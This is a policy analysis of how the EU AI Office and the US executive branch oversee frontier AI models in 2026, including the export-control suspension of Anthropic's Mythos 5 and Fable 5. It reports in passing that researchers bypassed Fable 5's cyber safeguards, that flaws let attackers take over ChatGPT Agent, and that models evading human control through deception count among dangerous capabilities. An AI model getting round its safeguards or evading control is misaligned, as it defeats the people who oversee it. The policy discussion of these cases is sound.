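The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

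### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and other figures are close. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the whole office had 145 staff, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

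Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has 145 staff in total, but much of it does other work, such as promoting AI research and adoption. The two teams closest to enforcement have 72 people between them, less than half the recommended number. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which would bring those teams to 110 people if they received all of the posts. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

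The difficulty of each case matters more than the number of supervisors. Developers run most of the safety tests themselves, so the AI Office has to find weaknesses in evidence that much larger and better-paid teams have prepared. Since the 2026 amendment, the office has also had to supervise chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

The office does have some help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the office's lead scientific adviser. It also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build on a developer's model. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful because outsiders have almost no other way to learn of incidents inside a laboratory. Christoph notes that few people are qualified to assess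 frontier models, so the Commission cannot make up the shortage simply by hiring outside evaluators.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that because its team is small, the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right for the safety duties, where one bad failure could do enormous harm, but it fits less well with the copyright requests, which covered more than 30 companies.

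### Is enforcement too slow?

In July, before the enforcement powers took effect, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said Europe's response to the Hugging Face incident "has been silence". Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". In November, Pour Demain and other organisations, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results.

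The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, or "technical compliance dialogues". In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls them "a first tool of choice" and promises to continue them, keeping its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. There is a decent argument for this approach, because the duties are vague and the methods for testing models are still changing. Engineers can also explain a safeguard in conversation much faster than lawyers can describe it in writing, and a developer may admit a weakness more readily if the admission won't immediately become evidence against it.

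But informal talks leave little public record, and a company has less reason to make expensive changes if it doubts that a penalty will follow. The Commission may also have political reasons to hesitate, since most of the leading model developers are American. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

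The DSA is the best available comparison, because the Commission enforces it directly against some of the same companies. Its main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but imposed no fines in the first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, it will have moved about as fast under the AI Act, with fewer staff and less experience.

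The DSA record is less encouraging on how long cases take. The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. At that pace, it would decide on the 2026 incidents around the end of 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models involved several times. A fine could still deter other developers, but it wouldn't change the models people used in the meantime.

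Binding commitments could change a developer's practices much sooner, provided they are specific enough for the AI Office to check. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

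## How does the US president regulate frontier models without a statute?

The president can use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, or ask developers to cooperate. President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, including an unpublished framework for examining the most capable models before release. The Commerce Department can also use export controls against developers, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

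### Biden's reporting duty

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 dealt with everything from hiring to health care, but its main duties for developers concerned "dual-use foundation models". According to the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally without hand-made labels
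- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- is applicable in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or could easily be modified to do so.

Biden's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible, because a thief who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards.

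With no AI statute to rely on, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Congress wrote these powers partly so that the government could study whether US industry is able to support national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to require information from developers on:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack
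- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had written guidance, Biden's executive order required developers to give the government the results of any tests they had conducted on dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication. It did not require them to run any tests, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to carry out evaluations. The order also did not let the government stop a release.

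Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models. He based those rules on a different law, which covers international economic emergencies.

Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). A company planning a large training run in August, for example, would have had to notify Commerce by 15 April. It would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. It would have had to report every quarter until it had declared seven times in a row that it had nothing to report.

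Reporting would not have taken much work. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The proposal covered only US companies and people located in the US, so a foreign developer with no US presence could have sold access to Americans without reporting anything. The AI Act, by contrast, applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market.

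Commerce justified the rule by arguing that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software increasingly depend on AI, so the government must know whether the models are available, reliable and secure. It also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use models to develop weapons. These are plausible reasons to ask companies for information, but they would have been much weaker reasons to forbid the release of a model.

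Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had adopted the rule. The quarterly reports never began, and developers no longer had a standing federal duty to disclose their training plans or test results. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could direct Commerce to start again.

### The export rule on model weights

In mid-January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department also published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export control rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies would have needed a licence to export or re-export these weights, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The rule excluded models with published weights, since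 an export licence would achieve little once anyone could download them.

These would have been the first US export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. They would have restricted where the weights could be sent, so a company could still have released a dangerous model to American users without a licence.

The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that Commerce would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

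Commerce promised in a press release to withdraw the regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was itself legally a rule. Meanwhile, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the regulation.

### Trump's plan and the testing agreements

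Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, placed no duties on developers. He told officials to find and undo actions under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

The resulting AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, listed policies for federal agencies, so its effect depended on how they carried them out. Large technology companies liked its promise to cut red tape, and some AI safety advocates gave it qualified support, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Trump signed several orders alongside the plan, including one against "woke" AI in the federal government, as the law firm DWT (2025) notes.

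The plan also gave testing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Biden's administration had founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Both companies kept working with the centre after Trump revoked Biden's order and ended its compulsory requirements.

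The tests can be useful. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take over the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

But CAISI cannot require a test, and if it finds something alarming, the developer decides what to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

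### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump moved towards closer oversight after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a system for reviewing "covered frontier models".

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. Commerce, which houses CAISI, is only consulted. This choice of agencies fits the order's narrow subject, since the new category depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. Biden's definition also included biological weapons and loss of human control. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the new category.

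Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. The NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds that threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The order does not define a covered frontier model, which gives the agencies significant discretion over scope, according to the law firm Freshfields. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret benchmarks with the AI Act's public criteria. A developer can calculate its training compute, but it cannot tell from public information whether the NSA will designate its model. One benefit of the secrecy is that a developer cannot tune a model to stay just below a threshold it doesn't know.

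**Clause 3(b)** describes the voluntary framework, which has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
- It can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

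Suppose a developer wants to give its new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. It could give the government access from 1 September. Officials could look for ways to attack important systems with the model, and the banks and power companies could then fix their weaknesses before criminals had the same tool.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, and the order sets no deadline for public release, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out. Press reports often described the period as a review before public release, but a model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely if its developer agreed. The order also has no criteria for choosing those companies.

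An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, and shortening this to 30 helped win over the industry. But Trump stated that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials asked for more time.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as their legal authority for a licence, but the government can still block a release on other grounds, because another clause of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce's restriction of Anthropic's models under export law ten days later was consistent with the wording of clause 3(c), although it fitted poorly with its spirit.

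### The unpublished framework

Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly proposed edits. On 3 August, an official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official reportedly acknowledged that it was unclassified but added that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

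Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act four days later, and on 1 September it sued four federal bodies. In its *Complaint* (2026), it also sought the names of participating companies, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified benchmarks.

The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of them:

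- **The framework:** a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- **The legal authority:** a seven-page draft executive order from May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- **The trusted partners:** 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify the partners cleared for early access to a model.

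The government was clearing trusted partners more than a month before it finished the framework. It said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them.

The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Relying on that exemption seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless the government has since classified all or part of the document. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

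Because of the secrecy, developers' customers and foreign governments don't know exactly what the framework does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with other governments. The answers would matter to any developer whose models the EU's AI Office might demand to access.

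### What each legal power can do

The president has four main ways to influence developers, and they differ greatly in strength.

| Legal basis | What the government can compel | How courts can review it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports, records, inspections and testimony | A company can challenge a demand in court | At once for an executive order, more slowly for a final rule |
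| Export-control law | A licence before foreigners receive controlled technology | Narrowly, mostly on constitutional grounds or for exceeding legal powers | Within days |
| Procurement | Conditions on what the government buys | A company can challenge unlawful exclusion or retaliation | Quickly for new purchases, more slowly for existing contracts |
| Voluntary agreement | Nothing | Hardly at all, because there is no order to challenge | Whenever either side stops cooperating |

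The Defense Production Act gives the government good access to information, but its penalties are small relative to the size of frontier AI companies. A person who deliberately refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The prison term may worry executives, but the fine is far smaller than those the EU can impose.

Export-control law is much stronger. Criminal penalties reach $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison, and Commerce alone investigates violations and enforces the law, according to a text in the Senate record reproduced on congress.wiki (2026). The law restricts foreigners' access even inside the US, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". Most frontier developers have foreign customers and staff, so a restriction on foreign access can disrupt their whole business.

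Export control is also the hardest of these powers to contest, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

A dispute from the 1990s shows how a constitutional challenge might go. The government required a licence to export an encryption program called Snuffle, and its author, Daniel Bernstein, argued that this restricted his freedom of speech. A federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If that is right, a developer would struggle to defeat a control on weights on free speech grounds.

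The president can use procurement to set conditions on the AI systems the government buys. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, for example, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A developer can ignore such conditions if it is willing to lose the government's business.

Courts can stop the government from using that business to punish a company. The Department of Defense tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over its contract terms. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* reports that a judge temporarily blocked the sanctions, which would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argued that the government was retaliating against the company for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models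 for fully autonomous weapons and domestic spying.

None of these is a general power to license models. Under the "major questions" doctrine, US courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme requiring government approval before release would need new legislation. According to Just Security's analysis, courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme with no plausible basis in statute. Trump therefore gave up little when he disclaimed licensing in clause 3(c).

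The powers can reinforce one another, though. The framework is voluntary, but a developer deciding whether to join knows that Commerce can restrict its foreign customers and that the government can stop buying from it. This is why some critics call the arrangement de facto licensing.

### The case for executive action and the case against it

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The framework is dated 59 days after Trump signed the order, while the AI Act took years. A seven-page document is much easier to write than a statute. But if a new model can find serious flaws in hospital or banking software, the weeks before its release matter a great deal, and Congress cannot legislate that quickly.

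The executive branch also has expertise that most legislators and outside testers lack. The NSA knows a lot about how foreign governments attack computer networks and which weaknesses they exploit. It can use that knowledge to test a model without making the knowledge public.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also favors the design, calling a government benchmark of dangerous capability a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. This seems right for hacking, because the benchmark tests the ability directly, whereas Biden's order relied on training compute. The benchmark wouldn't help with dangers it doesn't measure. In the longer article of the same name, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) regrets that Trump did not make the system mandatory.

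Critics object to the discretion that the undefined terms give officials, who can decide which models are covered and help choose who gets them early without published criteria for either decision. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives a new model to one political party before an election and not to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but without criteria or a public list of partners, outsiders would find favouritism very hard to detect.

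The review may hurt smaller companies even if officials act fairly. A researcher quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* argues that models get better at finding software flaws gradually, so each release adds less risk than the order implies. The review could then become a bottleneck that only the richest developers can get through. This depends on how the government sets the threshold for review. If the threshold covers only a few companies' best models, most small developers will never face review, but they cannot check this while the threshold is secret.

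Secrecy can also make safety work harder. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of it. Protect Democracy notes that those researchers cannot know whether the federal review tests for the same failure. The government has a good reason to hide its test questions, because they could help attackers, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure, the terms of participation and the criteria for choosing partners.

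Executive rules are also unstable. Between October 2023 and August 2026, the executive branch imposed and withdrew a reporting duty, issued a licensing rule for model weights that Commerce dropped two days before companies had to comply, and set up a new review system under different agencies. Quick reversal is useful when a rule is bad, but it discourages companies from spending money to comply with rules that may not last.

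Some of the new programmes also depend on Congress. Under another section of Trump's order, the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities. Companies that do so rely on legal protections in a 2015 statute. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then renewed them only for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that without another renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

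The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress grant a clear but temporary power to restrict models. A president could still act within hours, but would have to disclose and explain the decision, and defend it in court if challenged.

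## What happened when Washington blocked, and Brussels sought, access to the same models?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 at the end of June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 under a voluntary arrangement. US and EU law could force a developer to choose between obeying an American ban and meeting a European demand for access, but no developer has yet faced that choice.

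### Brussels asks for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but decided not to release it publicly because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it shared a version called Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme whose members use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools. The first members were mainly American, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, though the UK's AI Security Institute could also test the model. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the total at about 200 organisations by June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

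No EU agency was among the first members, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were furious. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French liberal, said the EU "must have access to Mythos on equal terms" and worried that Washington might be behind the exclusion. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* also reports another explanation, from Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge. He thought Anthropic might simply want the best testers and the fewest leaks, since the British institute had a track record and the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

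In May, Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told MEPs that her office had talked to the company but had not obtained access. OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission to offer access to OpenAI's own new cyber model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

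At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source as saying that the priority was a framework for "secure access". heise online reported that it was unclear how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. At this point, nothing public suggested that the US government was holding up the talks.

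### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing members.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses such letters to impose an export licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports in *License to model* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

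Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans. Checking customers at login would not have been enough, because many people use a model through another company's software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that export rules could apply to those indirect requests. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and some early Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

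The government acted because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered and about who had refused to cooperate.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

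Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone, because nobody can yet make safeguards that never fail. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the order took good tools away from defenders without reducing any real risk.

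Anthropic gave a more detailed account than the government did. The company later reported that several weaker models, including one from China, had found the same flaws. If so, the ban denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's technical case to examine.

Two days after the order, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the risk "a shared challenge" and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The Commission could do little else, because the AI Act lets it examine, restrict or withdraw a model sold in Europe but does not let it make a company, let alone a foreign government, keep supplying one.

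### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model, and its legal case had some weak points. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

Model weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because they are a technology that someone could copy and take abroad. But when a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text is sent back and forth. A control on weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but hardly any customers.

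Commerce could also try to control what the model writes. Export law covers information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

Finally, Commerce could treat any remote use of the model as an export. It took this approach in the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm notes that Commerce had said roughly the opposite about cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, all still on its website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce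 lacked that power.

Commerce cited two legal provisions. One lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The second is a strange basis for barring a Danish hospital or a Canadian lawyer from the models, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide ban on these grounds "without precedent".

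Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. Commerce soon lifted the restrictions, so the court may never decide whether remote use is an export, and Commerce could treat it as one again.

### Access returns, to Americans first

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

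Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised US officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power for government research.

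Mythos 5 became available again only to approved US organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing members, including international ones. Although the legal ban had ended, Washington still had some influence over which foreign organisations got the model. The same day, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

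A week later, the European Commission complained in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use frontier models. It promised a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026, with criteria for which European organisations should get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities and how developers can grant it safely. The Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access. But it will be guidance and put no new obligations on developers, so Anthropic could still refuse access.

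MEPs finally held their hearing with Anthropic on 14 July. They questioned Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, about the security of its products and Europe's reliance on American AI, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received the newer GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release, but got Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic offered it. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. An insider told Techzine that the British institute had not received 5.1 either (*EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos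 5 after a 3-month delay*).

Washington's ban lasted less than three weeks, so it can't explain the whole delay. The talks over terms began before the ban and continued for more than two months after it. Anthropic's coordination with US officials may account for some of that time, and negotiations over security and access to EU systems for the rest. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has published enough to tell.

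ENISA, the EU agency that helps European organisations defend their networks, got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra because their developers agreed. The power to demand a model for evaluation belongs to the Commission, which exercises it through the AI Office. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* is therefore misleading when it presents ENISA's access as an early example of the AI Act at work. ENISA's findings could alert the AI Office to a problem, but an agency that depends on a developer's permission is in a much weaker position than a regulator, especially if it finds something embarrassing.

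### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a simple procedure in which OpenAI proposed names and officials gave feedback.

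OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this "the long-term default" because it "keeps the best tools" from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI's own tests had not put the model in the company's most serious category of cyber risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request.

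The White House cleared a broad release after technical tests and more talks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the launch date as 9 July, so the restriction lasted about two weeks. Commerce did not need to send OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Does the US now have a licensing system in practice?

Trump expressly declined to create a licensing requirement in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, ten days before the action against Anthropic. Critics on the left and the right say he has created one anyway.

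*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing". Its main complaint is that nobody knows how to get a licence. It argues that even the administration doesn't know what safety measures would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly describes an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

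The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. It says OpenAI agreed to the government's request with Anthropic's experience in mind. This inference about OpenAI's motives is reasonable, since the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models. HSF Kramer, which advises businesses, reaches a similar conclusion, warning that the threat of sudden export controls "places significant risk around nonparticipation".

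The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that it used export controls on Anthropic only after persuasion had failed. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the June ban, Sacks had secured the wording against licensing because he feared that the biggest developers would gain control of a licensing system and use it against smaller rivals. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary.

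When Lutnick announced the return of Fable 5, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, GovConWire reports. His wording made the administration's position harder to defend, because "approve" suggests that the model needed approval.

Still, the US system is less general than the term "licensing system" suggests. Under an ordinary licensing law, nobody may act without permission, the law sets out the conditions, and a refused applicant can appeal. An American developer can legally release a new model without permission unless Commerce has already sent it a letter or some other law forbids the release. Even the letter to Anthropic restricted only foreigners' access, and American customers lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign ones.

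The voluntary framework also leaves out much of the industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not define "state-of-the-art". An equally capable open model would fall outside it, and most smaller companies' models probably would too.

It is fairer to say that the government has a veto over the best closed American models and decides case by case whether to use it. For Anthropic and OpenAI in June, this had much the same effect as licensing, and was worse in one respect because licence applicants can read the criteria. But both cases came before officials had finished the framework, and two cases are weak evidence of a permanent system. A better test will come if a developer declines a review and releases a covered model anyway. The framework is voluntary if Commerce then takes no action.

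Some of the critics accept the government having the power to stop a release, but object that officials can use it on anyone without having to publish their reasons. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, carried an argument for creating the kind of formal body that Trump's order avoids.

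### How the two laws could collide

The AI Act and US export law could make it impossible for a developer to comply with both. This could happen if an American company sells a model in the EU and the US Commerce Department then sends it a letter like the one to Anthropic.

1. The AI Office decides to evaluate the model under Article 92 and asks for access through an API, or for the source code.
2. The office's staff, and most of the experts it might appoint, are foreign nationals under US law. On the reading that Commerce adopted in June, letting them use the model is an export and requires a licence.
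3. The company applies to Commerce for a licence. Commerce can grant it, refuse it or take its time.
4. If the Commission's deadline arrives first, the company must break one of the two laws. It can give access and risk criminal penalties in the US, or withhold access and risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the EU.

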